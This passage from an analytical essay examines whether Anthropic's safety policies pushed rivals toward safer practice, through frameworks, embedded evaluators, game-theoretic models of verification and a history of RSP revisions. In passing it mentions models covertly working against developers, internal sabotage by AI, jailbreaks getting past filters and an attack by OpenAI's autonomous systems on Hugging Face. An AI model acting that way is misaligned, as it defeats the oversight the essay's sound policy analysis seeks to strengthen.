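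The dates fit the government explanation better for some companies than for others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published before companies signed the Seoul commitments. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published within weeks of the Paris deadline, after more than a year without following Anthropic's example. The deadline seems to have been the main reason those four published.

Anthropic may still have had a part in this. Amodei had presented the RSP to governments at the 2023 summit as a prototype for regulation, and the Seoul commitments contain much the same elements: thresholds, safeguards and a plan for when the safeguards fall short. If officials in Seoul could ask for frameworks partly because Anthropic and OpenAI had shown that companies could operate under them, then Anthropic also contributed to Meta's late framework. But that influence came through governments, and would not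 have reached Meta through competition alone.

Rivals also had their own reasons to add filters. A company that releases a model capable of helping with biological weapons faces lawsuits, bad press and angry governments, whatever Anthropic does. OpenAI had put a biology threshold in its own framework in 2023. Its models and Anthropic's were improving at about the same speed, so they would have reached dangerous biological capabilities at about the same time. You'd therefore expect filters about two months apart even if neither company was watching the other.

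The most direct evidence for separating these causes would come from inside a rival, such as a memo or a former manager's statement that a team got its budget for filters because Anthropic had them. Similar wording is weaker evidence than it looks, because two companies that both took METR's advice would also end up with similar documents.

The steps Anthropic took alone are a better test. In February 2026 it introduced Risk Reports, a public roadmap of safety goals, and a promise to match rivals' better safeguards, a package no summit had asked for. Williams and Freund hoped that other companies would adopt the reports and roadmaps, and encouraged them to make the same promise. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish regular risk reports of the same depth without being legally required to, Anthropic's example is the obvious explanation. But laws in California and Europe now require documents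 with much of the same information, which makes it increasingly hard to separate Anthropic's influence from legal compliance.

On present evidence, Anthropic probably caused the first few frameworks to appear sooner and strongly influenced the form of all of them. The evidence that it made rivals' practice safer is weaker, and consists mostly of the biological filters and what Anthropic's own leaders say about their influence.

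### Matching a rival downwards

A company that watches its rivals can also learn that it is being more careful than it needs to be. OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025 and added a clause that lets it loosen its own requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, and it must announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's.

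Anthropic had a similar clause six months earlier. The first RSP allowed for loosening only in an extreme emergency, but Williams and Freund point out that the second version, from October 2024, was much broader. If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own. It would then put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate. OpenAI may have got the idea from Anthropic. If so, Anthropic's example would have weakened a competitor's safety policy.

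There is a decent argument for such clauses. If a dangerous model with no filters is already on the market, a strict filter on a second model may prevent very little harm while driving away many customers. But when several companies have such clauses, the least careful developer can set the standard for all of them, even if each company follows its own rules. If that developer releases a model with weak safeguards, OpenAI could loosen its own to a level slightly above them, and a third company could then point to two rivals with weaker safeguards. The original RSP tried to avoid this race to the bottom by leaving other companies' models out of its comparisons.

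The promises can weaken even if no company has used its clause. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger line, and some had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. The institute's reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Williams and Freund had worried in the spring that companies would treat Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment as an excuse. That may have happened, but the claim needs as much proof as claims that Anthropic influenced competitors for the better. Anthropic's decision can't explain OpenAI's clause, which came ten months earlier.

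Against all this, Anthropic added a set of commitments that can push its safeguards up. They are in an appendix to version 3.0 of the RSP, and they cover three situations:

- **A rival has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's measure reduces the main risks significantly more than its own, and it could do the same at similar or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match or beat it. It won't necessarily delay a model to do so.
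- **All the relevant rivals are careful.** This applies to models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. If every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, Anthropic will delay its own until it is at least as careful as they are.
- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as long as needed to make that case itself, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.

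Williams and Freund like the promise to match a better safeguard and say it supports a race to the top. It commits Anthropic to following as well as leading, and following is the part of the theory that Anthropic's leaders discuss least. But the two promises that involve a delay can easily stop applying. One of them depends on every company being careful, so a single careless company would end it. Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at hacking, has no published framework and got an F for risk assessment. If Z.ai builds a model at the level the RSP describes and is otherwise unchanged, Anthropic no longer has to wait for anybody.

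It is also hard to judge whether a rival's safeguards are better. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether a given scenario applies, and will have to use its judgment. It requires "strong evidence", which rivals mostly don't publish. A company that keeps its excellent safeguards secret therefore puts no pressure on Anthropic to improve. OpenAI might also mistake that company for one without comparable safeguards, which is the first step towards OpenAI loosening its own. An outside auditor who could report that a rival's filters work would trigger Anthropic's promise to improve and remove OpenAI's excuse for loosening its safeguards.

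### The developers who never join

Adler described an adoption problem in April 2025. Even if the race only went upwards, some companies would not join it. His example was Meta's 17-month delay, which he thought was too slow for a race. A delay that long matters a lot if models become dangerous in the meantime. His argument holds even if no company behaves badly, because competition rewards a company for being somewhat safer than its customers would otherwise accept but never forces the last company to join in. A few careless makers would be tolerable for most products, since each mainly harms its own customers, but a model that can help someone start an epidemic can harm people who have never used it.

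The nine-company index supports his view. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai have no published framework, and Mistral still lacked a full one in July 2026. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had both promised one at Seoul. The reviewers thought any safety the Chinese companies showed came largely from Chinese regulation. Anthropic's example seems to have had very little effect on these four companies.

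Adler wants to add what he calls lifting the floor, which means setting minimum practices for every frontier developer. Two weeks earlier he had proposed a minimum testing period before release, so that a company that tests properly doesn't fall behind one that rushes. A rule like this would also make the race to the top less risky, because the leader would lose less by going first.

Anthropic does not dispute much of this. Adler attributed the idea that competition is enough partly to media coverage and partly to Anthropic's lack of an equally catchy phrase for the need to regulate. After Paris, Anthropic asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans. It wrote in RSP 3.0 that the best way to get its recommendations adopted is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough. The objection therefore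 applies to people who treat the race to the top as a substitute for rules. It also weakens Anthropic's case for being at the frontier if the race mainly improves two or three companies that were already fairly careful.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

The newest test began on September 12, 2026, when Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which committed Anthropic to taking in embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors who work within a company with access close to an employee's. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace of development. The same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too.

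This is the clearest case in the record of a competitor following Anthropic, because OpenAI made the same unusual promise within hours. But OpenAI also had its own reasons to want outsiders to vouch for it. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman made his promise after details had come out of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside access had also been growing for months. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR organized the pilot well before Amodei's essay.

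Both companies then had to carry out what they had promised. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) appeared six days after the essay and said that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that the company began giving a team from METR employee-like access on October 15. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

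OpenAI went more slowly. In September it published a list of principles for outside assessors, which, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported, included time for the company to fix problems before anyone publishes them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16. It named four organizations:

| Assessor | What it will do at OpenAI |
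|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; a second assessment, of its monitoring, is planned |
| Transluce | Review how well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception and similar behaviour |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

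These are respected groups, and some of their access is deep. Depending on the project, OpenAI is letting them see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. But several researchers told NPR that the access fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees can point out what an assessor has missed. Apollo's staff can speak freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

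OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The point about standards is fair, and Anthropic had made it too in its Accenture announcement. But it doesn't answer the complaint, because researchers were using Altman's own standard.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners and thought people should be glad that OpenAI was running the programme without being forced to. He also wrote that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. He noticed that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of voluntary pledges that companies signed in late September, and did not mention Altman's earlier and much stronger promise. He thought Goodfire's part in the programme looked a lot like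 contract work.

The length of the visits is another difference. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended in September that assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

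Google had taken a different approach two weeks before Amodei's essay. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) described a way to run outside tests on Google DeepMind's models inside cryptographically secure environments. This could make test results more trustworthy, but it can't replace an embedded evaluator, because even a secure test of a model would not have found the setting that switched off the filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

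OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on the day it was made, and after nine weeks had matched part of the practice. That is much faster than safety frameworks spread, even though the practice is more demanding. Outsiders could see almost at once where OpenAI fell short, because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its access in public. Anthropic's programme has had less of this scrutiny, and "employee-like" is still Anthropic's own description of the access METR gets. Most of OpenAI's pilots will be over by the spring of 2027, and OpenAI will then have to decide whether to renew them on the terms Altman promised.

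## Why safety claims lose force when nobody can check them

A business that uses Claude to write software finds out within days whether the code works, but it could use Claude for years without learning whether Anthropic's weapons filters cover all the traffic they should, or how hard it would be to steal the model's weights. The race to the top depends on customers, staff and governments rewarding the company with the better safeguards, which is difficult if they can't tell which company that is.

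### Safety as a credence good

Economists call a product a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, adding it to an older classification. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, illustrate the older categories with everyday products. Buyers know what they are getting when they buy petrol, but they have to inspect clothes before buying them and drink a wine to find out whether it is good. By contrast, a driver who pays for a new gearbox may never learn whether the old one needed replacing.

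Customers can judge an AI model's skill at programming by using it, but they can't judge most of its protection against catastrophe that way. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made this point in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI. They compared complex AI models to aviation software, which passengers have no way to evaluate. Waiting to see which systems fail is a bad plan if a failure might be catastrophic or irreversible.

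Even a fully informed customer might refuse to pay extra for a filter that mainly protects strangers. Outside verification can only help people who already want safer AI, including some customers, employees and officials, see who provides it. It can't make that customer willing to pay.

Competition does not reliably solve the information problem by itself. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) models customers who lack the expertise to assess a service before or after buying it, and finds that the market has no equilibrium free of fraud. This counts against the idea that honest sellers will win simply because there are several sellers. It doesn't predict that AI companies will lie, because the customers in the model are more like the driver with the gearbox than a government worried about AI.

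### Which sacrifices count as evidence

A seller who can't show quality directly might signal it by doing something expensive. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out when this succeeds, using a model in which employers can't tell how productive an applicant is. In its example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. Education doesn't make them more productive, but each unit of it costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5.

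Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education, and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who got the education would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 they would earn without it. A more productive worker would be left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. Only the more productive workers therefore choose the education, so employers can tell the two groups apart. Any threshold between 1 and 2 has this effect.

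A signal can separate the better type from the worse only if it costs the better type less. If education costs everybody the same, it can't do this, however expensive it is. Suppose half the workers are productive and half are not, and employers assume that anyone with less than 0.4 units of education is unproductive. Then all the workers get 0.4 units, and employers, unable to tell them apart, pay them all their average productivity, 1.5. Spence concluded that a job can have stable entry requirements that convey no information.

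A safety framework may be a weak sign that a company is careful, because a careless company can write one about as easily and governments now expect one. Outsiders may still learn something from a missing framework, but the existence of twelve frameworks does little to show which of the twelve companies are careful. A promise is a better signal if breaking it harms the company, because a company that intends to keep it then expects less harm from making it. But a broken promise harms the company only if somebody notices.

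Other safety practices vary in how much of their cost outsiders can see:

| Practice | Cost that outsiders can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back a finished model | Months of lost sales | Whether the company had other reasons to wait |
| Strict filters against misuse | Blocked harmless requests and annoyed customers | Whether the filters run everywhere, and what they miss |
| Long reports on risk | Staff time and some embarrassing admissions | How much work is behind them, and what nobody looked for |
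| Protecting model weights from theft | Very little | Almost everything |
| Monitoring models used inside the company | Very little | Almost everything |

Spence's condition applies to the visible sacrifices too. Delaying Mythos probably hurt Anthropic less than it would have hurt a company indifferent to safety, since Anthropic got something it wanted in exchange. But a delay would also do little harm to a company that lacked the computing power to serve many customers. The delay is good evidence of Anthropic's priorities to the extent that outsiders can rule out explanations like a shortage of computing power.

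A company that needs to save money and protect its reputation has the most reason to cut the safety practices that outsiders can't see. Rewarding visible safety could make this worse by leading companies to move staff from security to report-writing.

In Spence's model, workers look for jobs too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, which is why they need costly signals. Anthropic releases models several times a year, so it has more to gain from a good reputation. But a reputation for keeping promises is informative only if people would find out when a promise was broken.

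### When an activist supplies the information

Buyers don't have to judge quality themselves if someone else can do it for them. *Saints and Markets* (Feddersen and Gilligan, 2001) models a market for a credence good, one whose quality consumers never observe before or after they buy, with an activist who supplies information. In the model, the activist can change what firms and consumers do, and can leave society better off. Firms can even compete by offering different levels of the hidden quality.

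Egg shoppers, for example, can't taste whether the hens lived outdoors, but a campaigner can visit farms and publish a list of those where they do. If enough shoppers will pay more for eggs from the list, some farmers will find it worthwhile to let their hens out, even though the shoppers never visit the farms themselves.

Customers don't need to understand weapons filters to reward companies for using them, which is encouraging for the race to the top. But they do need someone they trust to check the filters, and that person needs access to the company's systems. Most outside critics of AI companies haven't had this access. They have read the company's own account, which they can check for contradictions and gaps but not against the systems it describes.

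### An inspection game

A checker with access still has to decide whether to use it. Game theorists model this decision with inspection games, in which one player chooses whether to break a rule and the other chooses whether to check.

Suppose a company gains 10 units by skipping a safeguard but loses 50 in customers, fines and reputation if a checker catches it. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, skipping is worth 10 − 50*p* on average, so the company complies only if *p* is at least 10/50, or 20%.

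The checker has costs as well. Suppose an investigation costs 3 and always finds a violation if there is one, and that finding one is worth 30 to the checker. Each cell of this table gives the company's result and then the checker's:

| | Checker looks | Checker doesn't look |
|---|---|---|
| **Company complies** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |
| **Company skips the safeguard** | −40, 27 | 10, 0 |

No cell is stable. If the company always complied, the checker would be spending 3 for nothing and would stop looking. The company would then start skipping the safeguard, which would make looking worthwhile again, and so the company would go back to complying. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each side is unpredictable and neither can gain by changing how often it does what:

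- The checker looks just often enough that the company gains nothing by skipping. That means 10 − 50*p* = 0, so *p* = 20%.
- The company skips just often enough that looking breaks even. If *v* is the violation rate, that means 30*v* = 3, so *v* = 10%.

The violation rate therefore equals the cost of an investigation divided by the benefit of catching a violation. If an investigation costs 6 instead of 3, the rate doubles from 10% to 20%. At 10%, an investigation would bring in only 3 on average, so the checker would not investigate until violations became more common. If an investigation costs more than the 30 gained from a catch, it is never worthwhile, and the company always skips the safeguard.

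Raising the penalty saves the checker work but doesn't make the company more careful. If the penalty for getting caught is 100 instead of 50, the checker needs to look only 10% of the time, but the violation rate is still 10%.

This changes if the checker can commit to a schedule. Suppose a law or contract requires checks 25% of the time, whatever they find. The company then loses on average by skipping the safeguard, so it always complies. But somebody has to keep paying for investigations that never find anything. This is a good reason to prefer the continuous assessments that GovAI recommended to visits made only when an evaluator expects to find a problem.

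Real checks also miss violations. If investigations catch only half of violations, the checker has to investigate 40% of the time to deter the company, and the equilibrium violation rate rises to 20%. If they catch fewer than one in five, the company will skip the safeguard even if the checker always investigates. More people reading Anthropic's published documents would not have discovered that filters were off on its contractor platforms.

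That gap looks like a mistake rather than a decision, so it doesn't fit neatly into a game about deliberate violations. But a company does decide how much to spend on finding its own mistakes, and the same calculation applies to spending too little. The company also partly controls the checker's side of the game. It decides who gets access and how much, so it can make an investigation easy or very difficult.

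### What silence shows

Outsiders usually hear nothing about whether a company is following its safety policy. How much that silence should reassure them depends on whether anyone has checked.

Suppose an observer thinks it 60% likely that the leading company complies. Someone then runs a check that catches half of violators and never flags a compliant company, and it finds nothing. Out of 100 companies like this one, 60 comply and pass. Of the 40 that don't comply, 20 pass anyway. That leaves 80 companies with clean results, 60 of which comply, so the observer should now think it 75% likely that the company complies.

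If nobody runs a check, all 100 companies produce the same silence, and the observer should stay at 60%. Some variations on the example:

| What the observer knows | Chance that the company complies |
|---|---|
| Nobody checked | 60% |
| A check that catches half of violations found nothing | 75% |
| A second, independent check of the same quality also found nothing | 86% |
| One check that catches 90% of violations found nothing | 94% |
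| There is no bad news, and a 50% chance that anybody ran the first kind of check | 67% |
| The first kind of check produced no bad news, but the company can suppress half of what it finds | 67% |

The second check helps only if it could catch what the first one missed. Two evaluators who test the same model in the same way, and never see the contractor platforms, are not much better than one. A critic who raises the alarm equally often whatever the company does is no help, and the observer stays at 60%.

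In the last row, a broad redaction right keeps half of the bad findings from the public. A clean report therefore loses more than half of its value as reassurance, even if the company has never suppressed anything. This gives a company that complies a selfish reason to want a narrow redaction right, or at least to let the evaluator say publicly that the company removed nothing important.

Without a check, a company that keeps its promises and one that breaks them both have a reputation of 60%. Keeping the promises costs money and earns nothing extra. This is the main way the race to the top can fail for lack of outside verification, and it can happen without anyone lying.

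### What a rival needs to believe

Askell and colleagues come closest to describing the race itself, treating the race to the bottom as a collective action problem between companies. Whether a company is careful depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to be careful, and on what it gets from each combination of the two companies' choices.

In a made-up example, two companies get 10 each if both are careful and 6 each if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets −1 and its rival gets 7. A company that thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p* expects 10*p* − (1 − *p*) from being careful and 7*p* + 6(1 − *p*) from being careless, so being careful is better only if *p* is above 70%.

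Suppose the observer in the previous example is the rival. When it is 60% confident in the leader, it does better by being careless. A check that finds no problems raises its confidence to 75%, and it then does better by being careful, even though the leader has behaved the same way in both cases.

Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust (*p*), a bigger gain when everyone cooperates, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for one that takes advantage of others, and a worse result when nobody cooperates. If the company that is careful alone got 3 instead of −1, for example, it would need only a 50% chance that its rival would be careful too. But if a careless company could get more than 10 by exploiting a careful one, no amount of trust would be enough in a single round, and the companies would need penalties or the prospect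 of dealing with each other again.

The analysis makes a large simplification in assuming that each company perfectly understands what the other says and does. The paper acknowledges that in reality it may be unclear whether a company is living up to an agreement, and that a company may fall short without meaning to. To address this, it suggests that companies let visitors into the lab, explain decisions about releases, and pay people who find flaws. It also suggests that they open up gradually, so that none of them risks much at any one step.

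### Pledges with penalties

A promise might also work if breaking it brings a penalty. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers take many steps towards a large prize. A careful developer gives up some of its payoff at each step. A careless one gives up nothing and moves faster, but a disaster may wipe out everything it has gained.

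When careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, the results depend on the risk of disaster in this way:

- Below about 33%, the developers are better off taking the risk, both individually and as a group.
- Between about 33% and 78%, they would be better off as a group if all were careful, but competition pushes them to be careless.
- Above about 78%, being careful wins without any help.

Developers in the model can pledge to be careful, but the pledge binds only if both sides make it. If one then breaks the pledge, the other developer or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. Developers who refuse to pledge can take risks openly without being punished. Over time, each developer tends to copy strategies that do well.

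In the middle range, adding pledges made development more careful than punishment alone did, especially when punishing was burdensome or weak. In the lower part of that range, the most successful strategy was to pledge, keep the pledge, punish those who broke theirs, and develop carelessly when facing anyone who refused to pledge. But when punishment was inefficient, some developers pledged and then broke their pledges.

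The promise in RSP 3.0 to delay a model if every relevant competitor is careful resembles these two-sided pledges more than Anthropic's original commitment to pause did. The model gives the change only partial support. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the developers who did best did not stay careful alone, but at higher risks the most successful made no pledge and were careful whatever their rivals did. Han and colleagues also assume that a developer always sees when its partner cheats. If it sees only half of the cheating, a penalty that slows the cheat by 1 slows it by only 0.5 on average, and if nobody can verify the pledge, the effective penalty is very small. They tested institutional penalties of both 1 and 0.5, and the smaller one prevented less carelessness in the middle range.

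The model also includes only the effects on developers. In it, the careless company loses its winnings in a disaster, but no one else is harmed. If the model included the people a catastrophe would hurt, the range in which taking the risk is best for the group would shrink, perhaps to almost nothing.

### Journalists as regulators

Researchers have used two related models to study whether the media could do the checking. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models users, developers, regulators and commentators, all self-interested. A commentator can either pay to investigate a developer, which always gives the right answer, or save the money and guess. Correct recommendations improve the commentator's reputation and wrong ones damage it.

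If guesses are wrong half the time and all users listen, investigating is better than guessing when half the sum of the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong exceeds the cost of investigating. With a penalty of 1 and a cost of 5, the reward must be above 9. If the cost falls to 0.5, any positive reward is enough. When investigating was the better choice, developers built safe systems and users trusted them, even though regulators did almost nothing. When the reward and penalty were both small, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased.

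This result is much better than the inspection game's, where some violations always remain, because the checkers are rewarded differently. Balabanova and colleagues' commentators get the same reward for correctly calling a developer safe as for correctly calling one unsafe, so they keep investigating even when every developer is behaving well. The checker in the inspection game is rewarded only for catching a violation. Journalists are mostly in that position, since it isn't very newsworthy that a company's filters are still running. An evaluator with a steady income is closer to the commentators' position, provided the income doesn't depend on pleasing the company.

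*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models AI development without regulators and with media that can make mistakes. Users can pay for a good source, follow a free one that is no better than a coin toss, or ignore the media and always or never adopt AI. With the paper's standard values, a developer gains 0.4 when a user adopts its product and pays 0.1 to make it safe. If every user followed the good source, safe development would be more profitable than unsafe development only if the source was right more than 62.5% of the time.

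In the simulations, good reporting made developers careful, but users then stopped paying for information because nearly every product was safe. Careless developers took advantage of these users until good reporting was worth paying for again. The researchers also tried almost 1.2 million starting mixtures of strategies, and 38.6% of them ended with every developer careless and every user refusing AI. Smaller simulated populations whose members sometimes tried new strategies at random could recover from that state.

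The cycle should worry anyone who relies on the race to the top, because success removes the demand for checking. It may also be too optimistic a picture of catastrophic risk. In both models, unsafe products harm users quickly, so trusting the wrong developer becomes less common. But if carelessness leads to a catastrophe once in twenty years, users can't tell most careless years from careful ones, and nothing prompts them to start paying for good information again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues note that their model covers only harm to the immediate user.

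### Leaders who would comply unwatched

All these models assume that companies are self-interested, which is unfair to some companies. Askell and colleagues call the assumption a kind of worst case and find it implausible, because the people who run and work at companies care about how their products affect others. They also warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling.

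The inspection game can also model a company with a conscience. Suppose a company's leaders dislike skipping a safeguard as much as they would dislike losing 12. Skipping it is then worth 10 − 12 = −2 to them even if nobody ever finds out, so they comply. Anthropic's defenders can reasonably say that it is such a company, and that inspection games therefore predict its behaviour poorly.

But even with a conscience, the same leaders will skip the safeguard if competition intensifies and skipping it gains the company 15. Farukh, Kerkhof and Loebbing (2020), in *Inefficiency and Regulation in Credence Goods Markets with Altruistic Experts*, model sellers who care about both their income and their customers' welfare, and so must trade one against the other. Leaders who face such a trade-off may also be bad at noticing when they have made it, as Zarkesh said of the motivated reasoning at Anthropic.

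More importantly for the race to the top, outsiders can't see the 12. The observer's 60% may be the chance that the leaders are sincere. Sincere leaders will keep their safeguards even when nobody is watching, but their policy looks the same as a cheat's, so a rival deciding whether to be careful can still rely only on the 60%.

Sincere leaders can show their sincerity by inviting a check, because they expect to lose less from it than a cheat does. Suppose a company loses 2 in staff time by hosting an evaluator, still loses 50 if it is caught, and gains 12 if it is believed. A company that complies loses 2 and gains 12. If the evaluator catches half of violations, a company that doesn't comply expects to lose 2 + 25 = 27, which is more than the 12 it could gain, so it refuses access. This kind of access meets Spence's condition, and agreeing to it is informative before the evaluator has found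 anything. But if the company restricts access so much that the evaluator catches only one violation in ten, a cheat expects to lose just 2 + 5 = 7, which is less than 12, and will invite the evaluator too.

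## Keeping, revising and breaking a commitment

An evaluator who compares Anthropic's practice with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) needs the policy to stay the same, but Anthropic published nine versions of it between September 2023 and July 2026. The company breaks a promise if it fails to meet a requirement in the policy, but if it deletes the requirement first, it hasn't violated the policy, and whether it broke a promise is open to dispute.

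### Telling a revision from a breach

A company keeps a commitment when the situation the commitment covers comes up and the company does what it promised. If that situation never comes up, the commitment is untested. The company breaks the commitment if the situation comes up while the original wording still applies and it does something else. It revises the commitment if it changes the wording before the situation comes up and follows the original wording until the change.

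A company that uses an escape clause still keeps its commitment if the clause's conditions actually hold and the company does whatever else the clause requires. Anthropic's second RSP, for example, let it lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. To use that clause, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models.

A company may also change a rule shortly before it would bind. The company has then violated nothing, but the rule has failed to constrain it when it was supposed to. Or the company may redefine the threshold that triggers a commitment. This is harder to spot because the promise itself, "if a model crosses this threshold, we will do that", stays the same.

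Four questions help to sort these cases:

1. Did the company announce the change before it took effect, and show the old wording beside the new?
2. How close was the situation the rule covered, and could the company already see that obeying would be costly?
3. Does the stated reason concern what the rule was for, and would it have been as good a year earlier, with nothing at stake?
4. Who gains from the change, and who had relied on the old wording?

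A company that announces in advance that it will break a promise is being honest, but it is still breaking the promise, not revising it. A change looks worst when it comes late and benefits the company, because that is what you'd see if the company had changed the rule to avoid obeying it. Even then there may be an innocent explanation, since people often find the faults in a rule when they first have to apply it.

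### Versions 2.0 to 2.2

Anthropic replaced the first RSP in October 2024, after reviewing its own compliance. It reported that it had finished its latest tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that its tests in one subject were not designed to give the promised warning margin of a sixfold increase in effective compute. It had also replaced a test of autonomy without updating the policy, though the policy could be read as requiring an update. These breaches were small, and Anthropic judged that they posed minimal risk, but outsiders would have struggled to find them.

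Version 2.0 then loosened the rules Anthropic had failed to meet. It extended the maximum gap between tests from three months to six, because the shorter deadline had pushed teams to test often instead of well. It also dropped the sixfold margin, because nobody could predict margins that precisely. Both reasons are decent, but the tests that were late under the old policy would have complied with the new one.

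Under version 1.0, a model that could copy itself and survive on its own would have triggered ASL-3. Version 2.0 made that ability a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing, because Anthropic had decided that the level it first chose did not justify the stricter safeguards. The new version also added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, along with internal reports on capabilities and safeguards. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a post by an outside critic, appeared the day the new version came out.

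The next change looked smaller but was more serious. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model, so that the rules would stay ahead of the technology. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, had cited this promise in reply to a critic who complained that the RSP didn't make clear when the company would pause. Version 2.1 dropped the promise on March 31, 2025, less than two months before Anthropic first applied ASL-3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its changelog that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups, so it is more practical to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level.

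That is a sensible reason, and Anthropic may have needed experience to find it. But the notice was poor. The summary of version 2.1 on Anthropic's policy page lists three "minor updates" but omits the dropped promise. The page also has no link to a copy marking that version's additions and deletions, so readers would find the change only by opening the policy's own changelog or comparing the two texts. The timing was also bad, and the change spared Anthropic some difficult work. Anthropic could say that the promise had not come due, because it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 only as a precaution. But a reader of the 2023 policy would have expected Anthropic to have defined ASL-4 by then, and it had not.

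Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, the same month as ASL-3. It changed a footnote about which thieves the ASL-3 security standard has to stop. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert employee working for a foreign government, but now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic argued that the biological danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a trick that gets past the filters) than from theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. For the automation of AI research, the worry was that a model might sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

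This time Anthropic gave good notice, with a redline and a full explanation, but the timing was very bad. The argument about insiders would have been just as good seven months earlier, when Anthropic went over the same question and clarified in version 2.0 which attackers were in scope. If Anthropic's security already met the old standard, the change was a minor clarification. Otherwise, the company weakened the standard days or weeks before it had to meet it. Nobody can tell which from the text, and an outsider would need access to Anthropic's security systems to find out.

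### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, was a complete rewrite. The previous text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), opened by describing the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. That implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Williams and Freund went through what became of this and the other main commitments:

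| Commitment | What happened to it in version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Implied pause if safeguards are not ready | Removed |
| Safeguards set out for two levels beyond current models | Removed; only the next level of capability has them |
| Security able to stop state-level thieves | Now a recommendation to the whole industry |
| A written case that risks are acceptable once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Removed, along with that threshold |
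| Thresholds for radiological and nuclear weapons | Removed without explanation |
| ASL-3 protections | Kept, as a promise that does not depend on rivals |
| Responsible Scaling Officer, staff complaints, yearly compliance review | Kept |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Added |
| Risk Reports | Added |
| A risk category for sabotage by AI systems | Added |

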